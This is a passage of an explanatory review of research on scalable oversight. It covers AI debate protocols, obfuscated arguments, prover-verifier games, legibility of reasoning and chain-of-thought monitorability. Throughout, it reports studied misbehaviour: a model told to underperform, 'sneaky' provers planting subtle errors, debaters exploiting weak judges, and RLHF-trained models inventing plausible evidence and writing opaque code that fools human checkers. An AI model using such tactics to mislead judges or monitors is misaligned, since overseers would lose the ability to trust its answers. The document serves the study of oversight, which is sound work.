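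Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of deliberate underperformance by telling the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy eventually peaked at a similar level to before. Some early solutions revealed the instruction with comments such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A model that had learned to underperform might be harder to correct, and early experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest that weak judges and long debates slow this correction.

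The second claim requires a low error rate as well as an improvement over a baseline. Buhl and colleagues count any incorrect answer as an error, and about a quarter of the answers in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were wrong even with debate. Many of the questions were probably too hard for the model, since it still got 23% wrong when trained on the true answers. A more useful test would use questions the model is able to answer reliably, because the remaining errors would then be better evidence of what debate rewards.

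The maximum acceptable error rate depends on the fourth claim. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and would need at least 50 bad ones to sabotage the research. An error rate of 1% would allow about 10 bad actions, while 25% would allow 250. Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that every error contributes to the sabotage. They also reset the data centre after each session so that errors cannot build up.

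The sketch also depends on the judge making few systematic errors. The judges in both mathematics experiments had systematic weaknesses, including a tendency to be swayed by long or emphatic criticism. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though good results there might not carry over to questions whose answers aren't known.

They also hold the critic to a stricter standard than Kenton and colleagues do. Their debate game must make honesty the best strategy for both players, so a critic that wins by inventing flaws counts as evidence against the game or its judge, even if the proposer's answers are improving.

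Buhl and colleagues want experiments to test whether debaters produce obfuscated arguments, and whether small errors in a judge's estimates can change the outcome of a long debate. The three 2026 experiments provide little evidence on either question, because their debates had at most four turns and the judge could read each solution in full. The debaters therefore never had to break a long argument into parts.

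## Can debate settle arguments too long for the judge to check?

An argument can be too long for a judge to check even when every step is simple. In recursive debate, the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step, so the judge only checks that one. This works if the debaters can find any flaw in the argument. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that people could build arguments with a flaw that neither debater could locate, called obfuscated arguments. Theorists have since designed protocols that avoid the problem for some kinds of argument, but there has been very little testing on natural reasoning.

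### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The debaters can narrow an ordinary argument the same way they narrow the count of primes below 2^40, except that Alice splits her claim into subclaims instead of halves. If she splits each claim into ten subclaims, three levels of splitting produce an argument with 1,000 steps, and the judge checks only one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces through the function, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that it describes a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

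If Bob is good at finding flaws, the judge has very little to read. Suppose the argument is a computation with a million simple steps, each combining two earlier results. Alice writes down every result, and Bob names a step he says is wrong. Naming it takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, the result of that step and its two inputs, or 23 bits in all:

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

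A judge would need to read only 43 bits to settle an argument of a trillion steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call the minimum number of bits a judge must read the debate query complexity. They prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. For an input of a million bits, they put it at about 20 bits, which is roughly the least possible when the answer depends on every bit of the input. Their upper bound for harder problems can be several times larger.

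Debate reduces only how much the judge has to read. Alice still has to write down a million results. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and tests with real language models as open problems.

### Debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work that began at OpenAI in 2019 on getting correct answers from experts when the judge is not an expert. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates with human debaters and judges. The questions were physics puzzles, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The debaters knew a lot of physics, and one argued for a wrong answer. The judges were online workers who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least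 one easy physics question wrong.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, then changed the rules to prevent those wins.

| How a dishonest debater could win | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Both debaters state explicit claims and objections, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
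| Making true claims that are misleading together | A debater can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing the meaning of a word during the debate | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question indefinitely | A debater pays points to choose the next topic |
| Overstating certainty | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Cross-examination is easier with AI systems than with people. When a debater makes a statement, the software saves a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy answers without having seen the rest of the debate. Suppose a debater argues that quantitative easing raised inflation, but uses "inflation" to mean consumer prices in one part of the argument and house prices in another. The copy has to choose one meaning without having seen which would better suit the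 debater's later arguments. In the debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

The new scoring rule removed the incentive for debaters to overstate their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The new rule heavily penalized being almost certain and wrong, so that accurate probabilities earned the highest average score.

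### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

These rules did not stop a dishonest debater from using an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater supports F with two claims:

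1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which claim to attack. The debater can split each claim again using new statements. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 steps, exactly one of which is false.

A similar trick works with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Quick tests show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. To say which claim is wrong, the honest debater would have to locate a factor. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause real trouble, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder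 than testing for primes. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

A 100-step argument may depend on every step being true. If the honest debater knows that one step is false but not which, they can do no better than challenge a step at random, and 99 times in 100 that step will be true. The table shows what a judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound can learn by checking more steps.

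| Different steps checked, all found sound | Chance of this result if one step is false | Judge's belief that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 95 | 5% | 95.2% |

By the time the judge is 95% sure, they have read almost the whole argument. The table also assumes that the judge never misjudges a step. If they wrongly reject one sound step in a hundred, a random challenge succeeds about 1% of the time against a sound argument and 2% against the flawed one.

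The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. An expert may reach an answer quickly with shortcuts learned from experience, but has to spell everything out for a layperson. Two of the honest physics arguments contained about 30 claims when they were less than half complete. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

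One suggested remedy is for the honest debater to start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that this approach will get messy, which is hard to prove to a judge. A dishonest debater can also make the same accusation against a sound argument, claiming that it must contain an error somewhere.

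The evidence comes from a small group who were also designing the rules and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It shows that skilled people can build such arguments, but not how often trained models would. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks were likely to find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. The argument must therefore be either short or robust, so that it would take many false steps to overturn the conclusion.

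### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to work through the argument once, whereas in the original theory of Irving and colleagues it might need an unlimited amount. The number of human judgments does not grow with the argument's length.

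Bob can now find the false step among the 100 by going through them in order and predicting how a person would judge each one. The proof assumes that both debaters predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

People often disagree, so in one version of the protocol debaters state probabilities. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would call its methods clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who call its methods clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

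Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The proof therefore requires that changing every estimate by up to ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most K × ε, for some fixed K. The number of human judgments then depends on K² instead of on the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely try to make such constants small, but a practical version would need far fewer ratings.

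A bigger limitation is that someone has to write down the whole argument, which recursive debate was supposed to make unnecessary. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument an AI system can check may be short, while the version a person can check is too long for even the AI system to produce. For the change to a program, Alice would have to explain in detail why every piece of the code works.

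### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the narrowing of recursive debate but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who splits claims into subclaims. Bob is the estimator, who only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. One round works as follows:

1. The round starts with a claim and Bob's estimate of the probability that it is true.
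2. Alice says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
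5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which starts the next round together with Bob's estimate for it.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the computer's draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if an answer drawn from Bob's first estimate matches hers, and the possible rewards grow each round.

Suppose Alice presents the flawed 100-step argument. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He gives each step 99% and adds that exactly one of them is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then chooses one of the 100 steps, says that 99% is too low, and the judge checks it. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is true and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case it is false and she loses 0.99. Her average gain is:

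0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Bob therefore wins without knowing where the flaw is. But he could give the same estimates for a sound argument with 100 steps. Alice would then gain only 0.01 by exposing his error, which may be less than the starting reward she lost. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if small errors cannot overturn her argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong if no two errors occur together.

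A majority vote can be much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Errors would have to affect a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, to overturn that conclusion. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A report on quantitative easing that relies on many independent studies might also be stable, but one that relies on a long statistical derivation probably would not.

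An honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer its subclaims. A dishonest Alice loses her advantage on average against some Bob with comparable computing power, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol should therefore not reward obfuscated arguments, though it may reject some sound ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as machine-checkable proofs and use this protocol for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

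A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original version's main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The guarantee that Bob can compete with Alice applies only on average over many questions, so a dishonest Alice might still win on some.

The phrase "comparable amount of computing power" is also justified only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. This is awkward because the best examples of stable arguments combine many studies. Bob may need much less computing power in practice, but the proof doesn't show how to train him. It constructs his strategy using the true answers, which nobody would have in a real debate.

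### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it. At the end, the judge checks a single claim.

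If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level. With d levels, his chance of catching her in one debate is at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows this for three levels that all have the same structure.

| Structure of the argument | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a false conclusion in one debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of studies, with two-thirds in favour | 4 | 1 in 64 |
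| Majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 100 steps that must all be true | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With a 1 in 64 chance of catching the error in each debate, it would take about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it. For the last row, it would take about three million debates, more than the million steps in the whole argument.

This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Each debater's best strategy is also to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to learn a special response to each strategy Alice might use. He doesn't need to judge the subclaims at all, which makes his role more like that of an auditor choosing which receipts to inspect than that of an expert opponent.

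The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If a protocol can use human judgment only by asking questions, the number of questions needed grows with ρ^d. Better rules alone therefore can't make it possible to check a long, fragile argument with few questions. An opponent who could find flaws more efficiently than by random sampling might make that possible, and the paper leaves open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

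*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and has one AI system prove its answer to the judge. One version requires that the result stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments are wrong, which is closely related to stability. This somewhat supports Barnes and Christiano's view that robust arguments are much easier to check than fragile ones, with or without an opponent.

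### Tests on natural reasoning

The physics puzzle debates tested recursive debate on natural reasoning, but with people as the debaters. The work on doubly-efficient debate, debate query complexity and sensitivity consists of proofs and worked examples. Of the newer protocols here, only prover-estimator debate has been tested on language models.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play the prover and the estimator on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset from the early debate experiments. The prover started with the claim that a particular answer to a question about a story was correct, and split that claim into subclaims. The estimator, which could also read the story, estimated the probability that each subclaim was true. GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 then checked the last subclaim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

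The prover and the estimator both started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou also tried Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to train the prover, but none of the models learned to play well.

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | With the smallest model, accuracy stayed near 60%, and errors did not fall steadily |
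| The prover splits claims sensibly | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support |
| Each side adapts to the other | The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final judgments are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In one debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the final subclaim had no direct connection to the one before it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. These problems reinforced one another because incoherent subclaims were harder for the judging models to assess, which made the rewards noisier and gave both debaters less to learn from.

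Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and argue that it is not just a matter of scale. Their results are too limited to establish this. They updated the prover only once every five training rounds, so the smallest model had at most 20 updates in 100 rounds. The prover barely changed, so we can't infer how a well-trained one would behave. Larger models did learn from debate in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, though it used a different protocol and didn't split arguments into subclaims.

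The experiment did not test obfuscation either. The debates had few levels, and the researchers did not plant hidden flaws or measure how often the prover exploited them. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the protocol. They recommend first making the final judgments reliable and the subclaims coherent, then training the estimator by itself, and testing hidden flaws only once training works.

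## Can models be trained to write reasoning that a weaker checker can follow?

Debate and related protocols need a model that can write steps a weaker judge can follow. Guan and Hou's judging models struggled partly because the subclaims they had to check were incoherent. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to follow. In 2024, OpenAI researchers found that they could prevent this by also rewarding solutions that a much smaller model could check. However, the resulting model solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers, and the researchers tested the method only on school mathematics.

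### Four properties of written reasoning

Written reasoning is legible if a reader can understand what each step means (clarity) and tell whether each step is right (checkability). It is correct if the steps and the answer are right, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. One problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is about Bart, who gets 75 logs from each tree and burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28. That is 120 days, so he burns 600 logs and needs 8 trees. Each of these made-up solutions gives the right answer but lacks one of the four properties.

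| Solution | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Three overlapping calculations in private shorthand, ending in 8 | Clarity |
| "Given the length of the winter, he needs 8 trees." | Checkability, because the reader has to solve the problem again |
| "He burns 590 logs in 118 days, so he needs 8 trees." | Correctness, because the number of days is wrong |
| "He burns 600 logs in 120 days, so he needs 8 trees," from a model that had memorised the answer | Faithfulness |

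A supervisor who only wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't need the model's reasoning to be faithful. Mathematicians often find a result by guesswork and then publish a tidy proof, which readers can check without knowing about the guesses. But someone who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether it is planning something harmful needs a faithful account, and a clear explanation may not be one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites research showing that models' written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced their answers.

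### Rewarding each step

An early way to improve written reasoning was to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) instead of only the final answer. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) credit Uesato and colleagues (2022) with showing that this supervision makes reasoning more correct, and Lightman and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023, with showing that it works better than supervising final answers alone. Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps, which is expensive and requires labelers who can already tell whether a step is right.

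Balcan and colleagues show mathematically how much a good checker could help. A model with a 50% chance of writing each step correctly has about a 0.1% chance of completing a ten-step solution without a mistake. If a perfect checker lets it try each step up to ten times, the chance rises to about 99%.

Real checkers make mistakes, and Balcan and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a right one, because the model can try again after a rejection but builds on an error that the checker accepts. Their checker checks only whether each step is valid given the steps before it, so a series of true statements that never gets closer to the answer could pass.

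### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues used a small model as the checker and trained it against a larger model that tried to fool it. The larger model, called the prover, came from the GPT-4 family. The smaller one, the verifier, had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. The prover played two roles, depending on its instructions. Each round of training worked as follows:

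1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In the first round, the solutions came from the untrained prover, and in later rounds they also came from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning. In its helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In its sneaky role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
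3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then started the next round from their original state, so only the data carried over.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round usually failed in the next, because the verifier had since been trained on examples of it. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with a small flaw. In one later problem, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to 4 gallons, and charged each flatmate $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need only 3 gallons and should pay $75 each.

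The goal is a helpful prover and a verifier that are together complete and sound. The pair is complete if the prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. It is sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties are achievable, but real models can only approximate them.

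The details of the reward turned out to matter. In the version that worked best, the reward for a solution was:

reward = role × correctness × (score − average score), if the score is above average

reward = −1, otherwise

Role is +1 for a helpful prover and −1 for a sneaky one, correctness is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the average is taken over several solutions to the same problem. If a wrong solution scores 0.4 above average, the sneaky prover gains 0.4 and the helpful prover loses 0.4. A prover in either role loses a full point for any solution that scores below average, so both have to be convincing above all.

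Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different writing styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of finding mistakes.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, rather than one thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues say poor tuning may explain both failures, but it is also plausible that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, or so similar to the prover that the prover can predict its mistakes.

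### Did people find the solutions easier to check?

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions from several stages of training, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. They collected almost 16,000 judgments.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. The paper reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when evaluating these highly optimised solutions as when evaluating less optimised ones.

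The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from one round to the next. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model. But it solved only about 60% of the test problems, while the prover trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

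Training against a small model also helped people, which is encouraging because the prover wasn't trained on human judgments. This is useful if such judgments are scarce. However, the training needed an answer key to reward the two roles, so it can't be applied directly to problems nobody can solve. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to others, but they trained on only one dataset. People could also judge the problems in under a minute, so the results are little evidence about a proof that takes a day to read.

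The game also trains a model to write mistakes that are hard to find. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This evidence is weak because the study had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the effect is real, a sneaky prover could help train critics by writing errors for them to find, much as programmers inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues.

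### Separating the solver from the translator

The legibility tax may exist because the prover works out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads, so writing for the verifier may interfere with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to rewrite its solution.

Kim and Lee tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026). They first trained a solver to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator was given the correct answer and wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones. The solver and translators were based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier on a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion.

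The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems that Kim and Lee kept out of training.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the tax, but this is less impressive than it looks, because it was rewarded in training for keeping the solver's answer. It did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be close to the solver's. Kim and Lee report that the rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check.

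The ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be a main cause of the tax. Letting a single model think privately first might remove much of the difference without a separate translator.

Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" only in the sense that it keeps the solver's answer. Its explanation can be completely different from the solver's reasoning. This is acceptable if the explanation is a sound proof, but it makes the text less useful for finding out what the solver was doing. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator almost always kept its answer. To discourage misleading rewrites, Kim and Lee penalised the translator for making wrong answers especially convincing, but this penalty also requires an answer key.

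### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Without an answer key, developers have to reward answers that people or their stand-ins approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to detect, using programming problems from the APPS dataset and questions about the QuALITY stories.

For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

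Thirty-five people then judged answers about the stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
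| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. People put in no less effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs.

Training made the model's mistakes harder to spot on both tasks, but in different ways. On the stories, its arguments read better. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its mistakes, whereas the trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. On the programming task, the trained model's code was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and a more complicated structure. People relied on their own tests instead of following the code, and wrong programs often passed. One such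 program passed every test the person wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique of this experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it had no way to recognise a right answer.

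They fixed these problems in one of the two story settings and switched to a newer model, and accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but restored the missing information problems, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. For programming, they found that around a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the tests with people, so they have not shown that a properly trained model would mislead people less.

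The original result still shows what can happen when a reward depends on how convincing an argument sounds rather than whether it is true. Someone rating the report on quantitative easing without having read its four hundred papers would give this kind of reward. But a strong model writing that report would know the papers and could earn approval by being right. Wen and colleagues' model could seldom do that on the stories, so the size of their effect is a poor predictor of what would happen with the report.

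### Asking for numbered steps

A simpler approach is to tell the model how to set out its work. In their 2026 training experiment, which had no critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the proposer to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, and penalised it for breaking the format. They expected short steps to be easier for the judge to check.

The model that had to follow the format improved more slowly than one that could write freely, and its accuracy peaked lower. It then learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics, but they didn't examine the solutions closely. This explanation would account for the lower peak better than the faster decline.

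The difference from the prover-verifier game may arise because Kirchner and colleagues' verifier kept learning from solutions that had fooled it, whereas Kenton and colleagues' judge never changed. A model can put a false claim in a short numbered step as easily as in a long paragraph, and an unchanging judge that misses the error once will miss it again. Kenton and colleagues also scored only final answers, so they could not tell whether the steps had become more or less accurate.

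### How readable is the reasoning of current models?

Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, much like the prover whose solutions became unintelligible. Even so, the models' written reasoning was very readable in 2025. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) used a model to grade the reasoning of other models on difficult tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 all scored above 99% for legibility, and none of the reasoning scored below 50%. For coverage, meaning whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 99% and the others about 95–98%.

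A strong grader may be able to follow reasoning that a weak one can't. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether small models could use reasoning written by 12 openly available models. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles used in American law school admissions. They gave a small model the first part of a solution and asked it to finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts.

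A solution's score is the small model's average accuracy after reading different lengths of it. For example, if the small model is right 30% of the time after reading a quarter of the solution, 50% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 95% after all of it, the score is about 61%. Reasoning that skips steps will score badly because the small model can't fill them in.

GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems of the 12 models, but its reasoning came eleventh for usefulness to small models. Its reasoning had scored above 99% with the grader in 2025, so reasoning can be clear to a capable reader without helping a weak one much. Models that solved more problems tended to score slightly lower for usefulness, with a correlation of −0.39, and controlling for the length of the reasoning hardly changed this. But Kimi K2 Thinking came third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well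 on both.

This test measures whether a weak model can continue correct reasoning, not whether it can notice a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues used only solutions with correct answers, from problems that all the large models had solved. They found some evidence that the scores predict how well weak models can verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but the link was weaker for questions that depend on facts. They also left out the leading commercial models, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

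For those models, outsiders depend on what the developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on legibility but define and measure it differently. It also cites findings by Schoen and colleagues that models' reasoning may be drifting away from readable language. To measure this drift, it proposes a common score from 0 to 4 for how well someone who speaks the user's language could follow the reasoning without outside help. A model calibrated against human ratings would assign the score. A high score would show that the reasoning is clear, but not that a reader could find a mistake in it.

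### Accepting an answer without following the reasoning

A checker may not need legible reasoning if it can test the answer another way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, analyses the case where a person accepts a model's claim because it passes a series of checks. The person doesn't need to understand how the model reached the claim, or even follow a complete argument for it.

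Suppose a model claims that the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) is a third matrix. Multiplying them by hand would take far too long. Freivalds' check is much quicker because it multiplies each matrix by a short list of random numbers and compares the results. If the claim is false, each check has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, whatever the model outputs. A false claim therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five checks.

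People make mistakes when they carry out checks, so the researchers adjust the calculation:

chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

Here c is the chance that the person does the check correctly, and q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly. If the person is right 90% of the time, the highest chance that a false claim passes one matrix check rises from 50% to 55%. Six checks are then needed to bring the chance of it passing them all below 5%. But the person may wrongly reject a true claim at each added check, so with six checks the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 53%.

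The method also works badly when a false claim has only one flaw, because a random check is unlikely to find it. Random checks rarely expose an obfuscated argument for the same reason. The researchers give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for clashes by repeatedly picking one requirement at random. If one requirement in 100 fails, the organiser would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, so it would be better to check all 100 once.

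The researchers have not tested the method with people. In simulations on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, one model questioned another about its answer. For some pairs of models, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they weren't. The questioning model rejected most of the wrong answers that the other had been told to defend. However, these simulations had no equivalent of the matrix check, which has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

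The report on quantitative easing has no equivalent either. A reader could check a random sample of its citations against the cited papers to estimate how often the report misstates its sources. But the conclusion could still be wrong even if every citation were accurate, for example because the report left out papers with contrary findings.

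## How could oversight protocols be tested on multi-step reasoning?

A judge can reach the right verdict on a long argument without following it. Most oversight experiments record only the verdict, so their results don't show whether the judge found the mistake, guessed, or trusted the right debater. A better test would also require the judge to identify where the argument goes wrong. This is possible because several datasets now include long solutions with the errors marked, but most of these datasets are small, and strong models already find many of the errors.

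### The right verdict for the wrong reason

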